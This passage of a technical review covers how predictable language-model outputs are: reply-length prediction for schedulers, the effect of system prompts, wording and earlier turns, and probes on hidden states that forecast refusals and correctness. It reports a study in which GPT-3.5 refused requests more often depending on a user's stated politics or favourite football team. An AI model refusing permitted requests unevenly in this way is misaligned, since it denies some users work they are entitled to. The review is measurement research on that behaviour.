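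The system prompt may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used one throughout, and in their separate test on 500 programming tasks, it usually shortened replies and often made their lengths more consistent. None of the three studies tests whether this could explain such a large gap.

The two sides also have different theories of how a reply ends. Zheng and colleagues assume that each reply settles early into a style with its own chance of stopping at each token. A few replies, such as detailed explanations, may have a very low chance of stopping, so they run long and give the distribution of lengths a heavy tail. Shi and colleagues treat a reply as a series of segments, such as sentences or list items. With many segments, variations in their lengths partly cancel, so the total length is close to normally distributed. For one prompt with long replies, they used all 200 samples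 to estimate the chance of stopping at each length, which rose from almost zero to almost one over about 350 tokens.

The size of the limit depends on how reply lengths are distributed. If the chance of stopping were the same at every token, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean, and even the best guess would miss by about 69% of the mean length. Shi and colleagues give 74%, but that is the error from guessing the mean instead of the median. For the near-normal lengths they measured, the best guess would typically miss by about 12%.

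### What a scheduler does with a predicted distribution

A simple scheduler predicts one length for each request and serves the shortest first. Zheng and colleagues instead trained a predictor to read the prompt and estimate the centre and spread of its length distribution. Their scheduler gives each request a score and serves the lowest first:

score = expected length + β × average length of the longest 10% of replies

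The second term penalises requests that might produce very long replies. The weight β rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue grows, because a long reply then delays more people. The score also falls as a request waits, so that those with long replies are eventually processed.

At 100 requests per second, this scheduler reduced the average delay per token to 0.67 seconds, a reported 2.31-fold improvement over the 1.55 seconds of the best alternative tested, which predicts only how replies rank by length. In a separate task, generating 3,000 pieces of synthetic data took 98 seconds instead of 140. Using the expected length alone, without the penalty for long tails, gave a delay of 0.75 seconds per token, so most of the reduction in delay did not depend on that penalty.

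All the predictors in the main comparison learned from 900,000 replies, but the new one used 20 replies to each of 45,000 prompts and the older ones used one reply to each of 900,000 prompts. When Zheng and colleagues trained the older predictors on the repeated replies instead, the schedulers using them became slower, and the delay for the best one rose from 1.55 to 2.42 seconds. Repeated replies helped the new predictor, which was designed to learn a distribution, but for the older ones they did not make up for having fewer distinct prompts.

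*OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a practical gain from predicting lengths. Its predictor, which reuses the small drafter model that some servers already run for speculative decoding, reduced the 99th-percentile delay for short requests by 34.8%.

Better predictions do not always lead to better service, though. In *Beyond Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their own scheduler, which does not predict lengths, with one that knew every length exactly and always served the request with the least work left. Their scheduler's 99th-percentile completion time was up to 35% to 50% lower. Even with perfect predictions, always favouring short requests can leave long ones waiting, and interrupting a long reply can force the server to repeat calculations.

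## Dependence on wording and on the full conversation

A predictor may not receive part of the subject model's input, such as the system prompt, earlier turns, saved memories about the user, or the results of a web search or other tool. Or it may receive the whole text but reduce it to features that are almost the same for two prompts that the subject model responds to very differently. Collecting the missing input solves the first problem, but the second calls for better features or more training examples.

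### The cost of omitted context

Suppose a model refuses a message with probability 0.9 under one system prompt and 0.1 under another, and each prompt appears in half of the conversations. A predictor that has the system prompt can guess "refused" under the first and "answered" under the second, and will be right 90% of the time. Without the system prompt, the refusal probability is 0.5, so no predictor can be right more than 50% of the time.

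The total variance of the outcome is 0.25. The difference between the system prompts accounts for 0.16 of this, and sampling noise accounts for the other 0.09. The R-squared ceiling for this message is therefore 0.64 if the predictor's input includes the system prompt and zero if it doesn't.

The loss is smaller when one context is much more common than the others. If 95% of the messages came with the stricter system prompt, always guessing "refused" would be right 86% of the time, and knowing the system prompt would raise accuracy by only four percentage points. But a predictor that learned to guess this way would be right only 10% of the time at a service that always used the more lenient system prompt with the same subject model.

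### Who the user claims to be

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested whether GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, refused some users more often than others. Each conversation began with a short biography that revealed the user's politics, age, gender, ethnicity or favourite American football team. A sensitive request followed. They sent more than 225,000 requests at a temperature of 1 and used GPT-4o to label the refusals.

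GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse a political request when it clashed with the user's politics. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these refusal rates, assuming equal numbers of conservative and liberal users.

| Request | Refusals, conservative users | Refusals, liberal users | Best accuracy without the user's politics | Best accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% | 60% | 66% |
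| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% | 54% | 64% |

A gap of about 30 points is a large bias, but the user's politics would explain only about 11% of the variance in refusals of right-leaning requests and 8% for left-leaning ones. GPT-3.5 often refused and often answered users in both groups, so a predictor given only the group and the type of request would still make many mistakes. Including the text of the request could improve its predictions.

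The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary requests, because Li and colleagues tried each request with 22 biographies and kept only the requests that GPT-3.5 refused for at least one biography but not all.

Some of the details that affect refusals seem irrelevant. Simulated fans of the Los Angeles Chargers received more refusals than fans of most other teams. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more its simulated fans' pattern of refusals resembled that of conservative users, with a correlation of 0.42. Even two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group sometimes led to different refusal rates, at least for requests for censored information. A log that recorded only the user's demographic group would therefore omit some of the details that affect refusals.

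ChatGPT can also save details about a user and use them in later conversations. A predictor that reads only the current conversation would miss those details. Li and colleagues mention this possibility, but they put the biographies in the conversation itself and did not test saved memories.

### System prompts and tools

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested the effect of small changes to the system prompt. They gave 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values, on topics such as religion, abortion and national pride. The system prompt told the model to answer as a human being, in one of three tones (neutral, friendly or combative) and one of ten wordings, such as "average person" or "typical individual". They also repeated one system prompt with ten random seeds to measure sampling noise.

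They placed ten of the models on a map that researchers use to compare countries' values, leaving out the other two because they refused too many of the questions. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by at most 0.11. The open models ran at temperature zero in this part of the experiment, so random draws cannot explain these shifts.

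Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer to each question in all ten repetitions, but its answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable varied across system prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale. The repetitions used deterministic settings, so they do not show how much its answers would vary with ordinary sampling. Under deterministic settings, a predictor could in principle be right every time, but only if it was given the system prompt.

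The system prompt sometimes affected whether a model answered. AceGPT 7B, a model for Arabic speakers, always refused the question about national pride and refused other questions only in some tones. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 system prompts, so predicting those refusals would not require the system prompt.

These system prompts differ much less than those of real services, which may forbid whole topics or supply pages of instructions. Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, add more context. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 22,198 attempts at tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The attempts came from 17 models in six harnesses, the programs that set an agent's system prompt, give it tools and run it step by step.

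Some harnesses suited some models better than others, and the effect on a model's overall score had a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The effect on single tasks could be much larger, because gains on some tasks would offset losses on others in the overall score.

### Earlier turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user gives the details of a task gradually. They split existing benchmark instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later says how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

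"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks, including programming and database queries. Average performance was 90% when models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. It fell for every model, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even in two-turn conversations. A fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%. The paper reports larger average drops, 39% in its abstract and 35% in its first figure, possibly because it averages the relative drops of different models and tasks.

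Laban and Hayashi also gave models all the pieces of the instruction at once, as a list, to separate the effect of several turns from the effect of rewording. If a model does well with both the original instruction and the list but badly in conversation, its performance drops because the instruction is split across turns.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Performance in the best conversations fell only slightly, but the gap between the best and worst conversations about the same task grew a lot. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on it after the user supplied the correct details.

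What counts as sampling noise changes during a conversation, because each sampled reply becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose a model makes the right assumption in its first reply half the time. Its final answer is correct 90% of the time after a right assumption and 30% of the time after a wrong one. Before the conversation starts, the chance of a correct final answer is 60%, so the accuracy ceiling for predicting whether it will be correct is also 60%. A predictor that reads the first reply can be right 80% of the time, by guessing "correct" after a right assumption and "incorrect" after a wrong one.

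This doesn't help a predictor that reads only the user's last message. In the snowball example, that message might be that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, and the predictor can learn almost nothing from it about whether the model has already made a mistake.

The simulated user's choices also varied between conversations, so the model's sampling was not the only source of inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand and found simulation errors in fewer than 5% and errors that disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%. They expect real conversations to be harder, because real users change the subject and may never supply all the details.

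Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants, rather than lacking the ability to do these tasks. They report that a method for correcting this misunderstanding substantially reduces the loss in performance. If they are right, the user knows some of the missing information but has not written it down, so a log of the conversation will not contain it until they do.

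### Whether context counts as noise

The effect of context on a model's replies is noise only to someone who cannot see the context. The company that runs a service can log the full input and give it to a predictor. An outside observer who collects users' messages without the system prompts cannot do this, so the effect of the system prompts is noise to that observer, as is the effect of undisclosed changes to the server.

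A company can send the same message twice to measure how much logging the context would improve its predictions. In the example with refusal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two replies under the same system prompt differ in outcome 18% of the time. If the company draws a system prompt at random for each reply, they differ 50% of the time. Half of each rate is the variance that the best predictor cannot explain, which is 0.09 with the system prompt and 0.25 without it. Logging the system prompt could therefore reduce the unexplained variance by 0.16.

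Logging the context raises the ceiling, but a real predictor may need many more examples to get close to it. If a service uses two system prompts thousands of times each, a predictor can easily learn the difference between them. Long conversations rarely repeat, so a predictor has to learn which kinds of earlier statement matter, and these may include unexpected ones, such as a mention of a favourite football team.

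### Prompts that look alike to the predictor

Even a predictor with the full input can treat two different prompts as the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to the questions in existing benchmarks and checked whether models still answered correctly. Putting five quotation marks before and after the question lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on six multiple-choice benchmarks from 43.5% to 21.9%, and that of Qwen 3 8B from 78.5% to 62.0%. Putting five spaces in the same places made no difference to Qwen's accuracy.

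A predictor that counts words and ignores punctuation could not tell whether a question had the quotation marks.

Many predictors instead use embeddings, which are vectors designed to represent a text's meaning. Romanou and colleagues compared the embeddings of original and altered questions, excluding paraphrases, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.962, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors are not identical, so a predictor could in theory tell the questions apart, but it would need many examples to learn that such a small difference matters, because most predictors give similar guesses for similar inputs.

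A model can be sensitive to wording and still be easy to predict. Romanou and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 32B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The model solved 37.2% of the original problems but only 0.9% after they added typos, split words or made similar changes. The models often copied the damaged words into their programs, which then failed to run. A predictor that detected the damage could always predict failure and be right 99% of the time, compared with 63% on the original problems.

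### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues used the law of total variance, as Wang did, to work out how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording. Their full formula has three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of a question + variance between repeated runs of a wording

The variance between questions measures how much they differ in difficulty, because it compares each question's average result over all its wordings. Each wording was run only once, so the estimate of variance between wordings also includes the variance between runs, which could not be measured separately.

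This makes the reported share for wording an upper bound. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, however the question is worded. With one run per wording, it would get about 70% of the wordings right and 30% wrong, and the analysis would attribute all the variation to wording, even though wording had no effect.

They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the prompts in 15 ways, including typos, extra spaces, added personas and paraphrases. Wording accounted for up to about half of the variance for most of the open models, and for less than that, but above about 25%, for the two commercial models.

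The remaining share of the variance is the R-squared ceiling for a predictor that is given the content of the user's question but not its wording. This ceiling is about 0.5 for most of the open models and below about 0.75 for the commercial ones. It does not depend on how much of the other variance comes from wording and how much from repeated runs, because such a predictor could not explain either. That split determines how much a predictor would gain from being given the exact wording.

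That gain could be large for the open models. Romanou and colleagues assumed nearly deterministic replies. In the earlier caching experiment at temperature zero, rounding differences changed the correctness of only about 2% of answers. So most of the wording share is probably a real effect of wording, although hosted models such as GPT-5 may vary more between runs.

The share also depends on which changes the researchers chose. Each kind of change counted equally, and some were severe. The default typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most users make. Few real prompts are as garbled as the altered questions, although a judge model rated 99.8% of 2,400 questions with typos, missing words, or split or merged words as still containing the information needed to answer them.

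Some answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and quotation marks. Random guessing would normally do better on multiple-choice questions, so many of its replies probably did not follow the required format.

Messing found that wording accounted for a much smaller share of the variance, 2.7%, on MMLU, one of the same benchmarks. Differences between questions accounted for about 80%, and differences between models and their particular strengths for about 17%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt.

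These figures describe the variance of a benchmark's average score, not of single answers. The study used 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Averaging divides the variance between repeated runs by 57,600, the product of these numbers, but divides the variance between questions by only 200. Random variation can therefore almost disappear from the average and still make single answers hard to predict. The 2.7% does not contradict the share of about half in *Brittlebench*.

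Messing also tried a fifth wording that did not tell the models to answer with a letter. Many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer, and Messing excluded this wording from the analysis. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share from 2.7% to 70%, so a share for wording means little without a list of the wordings tested.

In a separate analysis of safety ratings, Messing varied the judge models and their instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and all terms involving the judge together accounted for 73%. A refusal predictor trained on one judge's labels may therefore score badly against another's, even if the subject model's replies have not changed.

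### Varying several things at once

A crossed design tests every combination of several factors, such as question, language and model, to separate their effects. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) used one to study 12,933 replies about 20 brands. Models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity answered questions from 15 prompts in eight languages, and a classifier scored each reply as positive, neutral or negative.

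| Source of variance | All languages | Without English |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 26.5% | 5.1% |
| Provider | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Brand | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Prompt | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Everything else | 69.3% | 91.3% |

Language appears to matter only because of the English replies. The classifier rated 36% of them as negative, compared with 0.7% of replies in the other languages. The English replies may have been more critical, or the difference may come from the classifier, because English was the only one of the eight languages included in its sentiment training data. Żatuchin's analysis cannot separate these explanations.

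The table does not give the share due to paraphrasing or to sampling. The 15 prompts covered different tasks, such as describing a brand or listing its weaknesses, so the prompt row does not measure the effect of wording. Only three prompts had repeated replies, and the last row combines sampling noise with effects that appear only in particular combinations of factors, such as one provider's replies about one brand in Polish.

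*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) analysed repeated requests for brand recommendations and found that the choice of model accounted for about seven times as much variance as the language. Żatuchin found that language accounted for more variance than the model in sentiment scores, so which missing context matters most depends on the outcome being measured.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) shows that a system's output can depend heavily on which model paraphrased its input. An automated decision system called Jev estimated the probability that each of 1,000 complaints should lead to a monetary remedy. The researchers varied the complainant's persona, the order of the options and the model that reworded the complaint. The choice between the two rewording models accounted for 47% of the variation in Jev's estimates between versions of the same complaint. This figure is not a share of the total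 variance, because it leaves out differences between complaints and the design had only one result per combination.

Separating the effect of wording from random variation between replies requires several wordings of each question and several replies to each wording. Haase and colleagues did this for the creative task, where wording mattered far more for the originality of ideas than for their number. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes a statistical model for the same purpose. It corrects for small samples, which would otherwise make wording look more important than it is.

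### Whether newer models are less sensitive to wording

Newer and larger models are less sensitive to some changes in wording, but the improvement is uneven. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy seven models in *Brittlebench* lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Added symbols or blank space at the ends | Added personas or other text | Paraphrases |
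|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models lost little accuracy when the prompt had extra symbols or spaces at the ends. Llama 3.3 70B was more stable than the older Llama 3.1 70B on this test and when the prompt included extra text. But typos and similar damage lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 10 points, and GPT-5 lost more accuracy from paraphrases than any of the open models.

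GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive. In a separate test, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. The estimates are also uncertain because they come from only six benchmarks. GPT-5's drop of 9.3 points, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 17. Newer models have since replaced both.

Many individual answers can change even when average accuracy drops only slightly. If a paraphrase makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, 20 answers change while the average stays the same. The variance shares measure this instability more directly, and they were lower for the commercial models than for most of the open ones.

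In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still changed with the wording or format of the prompts. The models' ranges of scores often overlapped, so a researcher could choose a wording that favoured one model over another. They also found that the average score of Llama 3.3 70B took no more rewordings to stabilise than that of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests the larger model was at least as stable.

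Large models were not always stable when the system prompt changed. For GPT-4o, the variation from sampling and system prompts together exceeded the differences between models on six of Nguyen and Ahmad's ten questions. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, more capable models tended to be more consistent when they received the whole instruction at once, but every model was very inconsistent when it received the instruction in pieces.

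## What the model's internal states reveal about the coming answer

Two prompts can be almost indistinguishable to a separate predictor, but the subject model has to process them differently before it can respond differently, and its hidden states contain the results of that processing. The length predictors TRAIL and ProD-D use these states, and similar probes can predict whether a model will refuse or answer correctly.

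### Building a probe

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether a probe could predict, before a model wrote any code, whether it would solve a programming problem. Di Cicco gave 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks, to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. For each problem, Di Cicco recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which is a list of 2,560 numbers at each layer. The model then wrote one program per problem. The labels were the results of automatic tests, which 178 programs passed and 266 failed.

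The probe is a logistic regression:

probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training finds the weights that best fit the labelled examples. With 2,560 weights and only about 355 training problems, the probe could fit the training labels by chance, so Di Cicco compressed the hidden states into fewer dimensions and penalised large weights. Di Cicco then tested the probe on the remaining fifth of the problems and repeated the process with 50 random splits. Each time, Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training problems, because picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result.

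The probe's average AUROC was 0.881. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, so the probe might just have been measuring prompt length, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.657. To check, Di Cicco fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the probe's 2,560 inputs, subtracted it, and trained the probe on what was left. The AUROC fell only to 0.842.

Length is a crude measure of difficulty, though. LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard, and a classifier that recognised hard problems from their text might also have done well, but Di Cicco did not compare the probe with one. Some failures may also be programs that exceeded the 1,024-token limit, in which case the probe was partly predicting program length. The reported margin of error, ±0.008, covers only different splits of the same 444 problems. For a new set of this size, a standard formula gives about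 ±0.03.

### Refusals and wrong answers in small models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used stronger text-only comparisons. The main test had 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some had well-known answers, some had obscure ones, and 488 were about events meant to be too recent for the models' training data. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 402.

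Kazei trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token and compared them with four predictors that didn't use it. One used counts of words and word pairs. The other three used features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. One of these three also used the question's subject, and another used both the subject and a rating of how hard the question was likely to be. The table shows the accuracy of the best of the four.

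| Outcome, for Qwen3-1.7B | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best predictor without hidden states | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 points |
| The same, recent events only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 points |
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| Correct or not, older facts only | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 points |
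| Correct or not, obscure older facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

The probe had a clear advantage for refusals but little or none for correctness. Every refusal was to a question about recent events, but the advantage remains in the second row, where the predictors cannot use that clue.

The subject model always output its most probable token, so the ceiling on predicting its replies from the full input is close to 100% on every row. The probe's errors must come from its simple form, its few hundred training examples or the labels.

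The probe's lead over the word-count classifier depends heavily on which labels are used. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers against reference answers, and a second grader, a Google model with web search, agreed with 87% of its labels. With the second grader's labels, the lead fell from 7.7 points to 3.9 for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness. The contrast between the two outcomes is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

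Refusals may be easier to predict because nearly all of Qwen's began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the model converts its final hidden state directly into scores for the first token. When Kazei converted the probe's weights into token scores in the same way, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe was therefore largely detecting the word the model was about to write.

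That first word did not determine whether the reply ended as a refusal. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and shifted its hidden state toward refusal. With a large enough shift, 97% of the new replies opened with refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing the hidden state, led to a similar share of refusals.

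The results also varied between models. For refusals, the probe beat the best text-only predictor by 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, and the smaller lead is within the variation between test sets. Llama refused 97.5% of the recent questions that it did not answer correctly, leaving only 12 wrong answers to distinguish from the refusals.

Llama's hidden states were much more useful for predicting correctness on two public sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The Llama probe's lead was 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Refusals accounted for only about a sixth of Llama's lead. When Kazei trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, the Llama probe kept most of its advantage over the constant guess, while the Qwen and Gemma probes lost theirs.

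Size does not explain the difference, since the lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Kazei suggests the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. No experiment has tested this by changing one model's training.

### Why these states cannot raise the ceiling

The full input and the model's weights determine every hidden state computed before the reply begins, apart from small rounding differences. A predictor with both and unlimited computing power could calculate those states by running the model, so giving it the states would not raise its ceiling. The states also do not contain the result of the random draw, because the software makes the draw afterwards.

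A probe's ceiling could be lower than the ceiling for the full input. If two prompts with different refusal probabilities led to the same hidden state, the probe would have to make the same forecast for both. An exact match is unlikely because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. But most probes use the state at only one token and a few layers, while the model also uses the stored results for earlier tokens as it writes.

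Hidden states can raise the ceiling for a predictor that has only part of the input. In the earlier example with two system prompts, a predictor that reads only the message can be right 50% of the time. The model's hidden states also depend on the system prompt, so a probe that could tell the two prompts apart would be right 90% of the time.

Hidden states help even a predictor that already has the full input, because the subject model has done the hard part of the calculation. A model with 4 billion parameters performs roughly 4 billion multiplications for each token, and a small classifier cannot reproduce them from word counts. A separate predictor could in principle learn how prompts relate to outcomes from enough examples, but a probe needs far fewer because it starts from the hidden states.

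### Information that a limited predictor can use

Claude Shannon's standard theory of information ignores how much computation it takes to extract information from a message. Under this theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use this example to argue for a measure that depends on who is reading the message.

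They start with a family of predictors, V, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f takes an input x and gives a probability to every outcome y. The family's uncertainty about the outcome is the lowest average log loss that any of its members can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x), over all f in V

The usable information in X is the amount by which knowing X reduces this loss:

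I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that a predictor in the family V can achieve without seeing X. Xu and colleagues require that predictors in V can ignore X, so the usable information is never negative. It equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and the R-squared of a linear regression multiplied by the variance of the outcome if V contains only linear predictions with errors of a fixed size.

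Processing an input can never increase its mutual information with an outcome, a rule known as the data processing inequality, but it can increase the usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, creates no new information in Shannon's sense, but it greatly increases the amount that an ordinary reader or text classifier can use.

Suppose a model refuses a message exactly when the message and the system prompt are in different languages. Both can be in English or French, and all four combinations are equally common. A logistic regression with one feature for the message's language and one for the system prompt's can do no better, in log loss, than give every message a 50% chance of refusal, because English and French messages are refused equally often, and so are messages under English and French system prompts. The usable information is 0 bits, even though the two features together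 determine the outcome. If the model calculates whether the languages match and stores the result as a number in its hidden state, the same kind of regression can use that number to predict every refusal. The usable information is then 1 bit, the most possible for a yes-or-no outcome.

A logistic regression that also had the product of the two features as an input could compute the match without the hidden state. Adding predictors to a family can lower its best possible loss but not raise it, so a probe's advantage should shrink as the text-based predictors become more powerful.

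Powerful predictors need more examples, however. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimates made from a limited sample. The bound is looser for more complex families of predictors and typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. A large text-based predictor may therefore do worse than a simple probe when both are trained on a few hundred examples, even if it would match the probe with a million.

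### After the first tokens

Hidden states from partway through a reply also reflect the tokens sampled so far, but a predictor with unlimited computation that reads the same partial reply has the same ceiling as a probe on those states. The probe's only advantage is still that it needs less computation.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested probes that used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reply. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. It answered logic questions at a temperature of 0.7. Kirin excluded replies that stated an answer within those 48 tokens. On the first set of questions, this left 412 test replies, of which 45 were wrong.

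| Predictor | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Text of the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.552 |
| Word-count classifier | Text of the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Difficulty | Prompt length and number of steps in the proof | 0.686 |
| Probe | Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Text of the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.770 |

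The probe clearly beat the word-count classifier, but DeBERTa, a larger neural network that processes words in context, did as well as the probe. This fits the prediction that hidden states should add less when the text classifier is more powerful. But when Kirin labelled each reply by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

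Much of the probe's advantage came from recognising hard questions. Kirin tested this on a second set of 1,164 questions, where adding hidden states to token confidence alone raised the AUROC by 0.153. Adding them to token confidence and six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of rules, raised it by only 0.053, from 0.681 to 0.734. The 95% confidence interval for this smaller gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero. The test was strict, because one of the six facts was which option was correct, and nobody would know that for a new question.

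In another comparison on the same questions, adding the hidden state at the last prompt token to the same baseline raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.709. Adding the states from the first 48 tokens of the reply raised it further, to 0.758.

The best evidence that the hidden states carry the outcome of the draw comes from pairs of replies to the same question, one right and one wrong. A predictor that has only the prompt must score both replies the same, so it can do no better than chance. The probe, which reads the hidden states, scored the correct reply higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A word-count classifier did just as well, at 75%, so the relevant part of the draw was already visible in the text.

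Both predictors may have detected signs that the model was rushing. In 78% of a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong reply stated its final answer sooner than the correct one. The probe correctly ranked 76% of the pairs in which the wrong reply answered sooner, but only 52% of the others. It was also close to chance on replies to school mathematics problems, where it correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs.

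A probe tested late in a reply may score well by recognising an answer the model has already written instead of predicting one. In an earlier version of the experiment, Kirin used everything the model wrote before its final-answer line. A later check of 1,557 replies found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by that point.

A probe can predict how often the model will be right from a given point, rather than whether one reply is right. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, paused models partway through mathematics problems and had them write a question about their own reasoning. In most of the tests, a second copy of the same model answered the question. Before the second copy replied, the probe used the hidden states from just before and just after the question to predict the share of resampled continuations that would end in a correct answer.

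The probe's Brier score ranged from 0.157 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models were right. If 85% of answers were correct, for example, always forecasting 85% would score about 0.13 against the individual outcomes. The choice of target is still useful because the same partial solution can lead to different answers, as Luo and colleagues point out, and a single right or wrong label would not show this.

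### When the answer is already visible

Text-based predictors compete best with probes once the reply is complete, because they can then use the whole answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write the conclusions that followed from logical premises. They compared probes with ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

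For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the ten visible features had an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. Combining the features with the probes did not help. The features worked so well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. Even before the answer began, four measures of difficulty beat every probe on new kinds of problem.

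The labels also affected this comparison. Villuri and colleagues first marked answers as correct if they contained the right keywords, and with those labels the features and the probes scored almost the same, 0.870 and 0.856. But the keyword method counted 15.7% of answers as correct, while the strict definition, which used two other language models as judges, counted only 5.5%. Whether an answer contains certain keywords depends partly on its length and form, so a probe can predict keyword labels without detecting whether the answer is right.

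They then designed a task in which the answer would reveal almost nothing. The model read a set of premises and a proposed conclusion, then answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one small change that made them invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time. Its reply was therefore trivial to predict but did not indicate whether it was correct.

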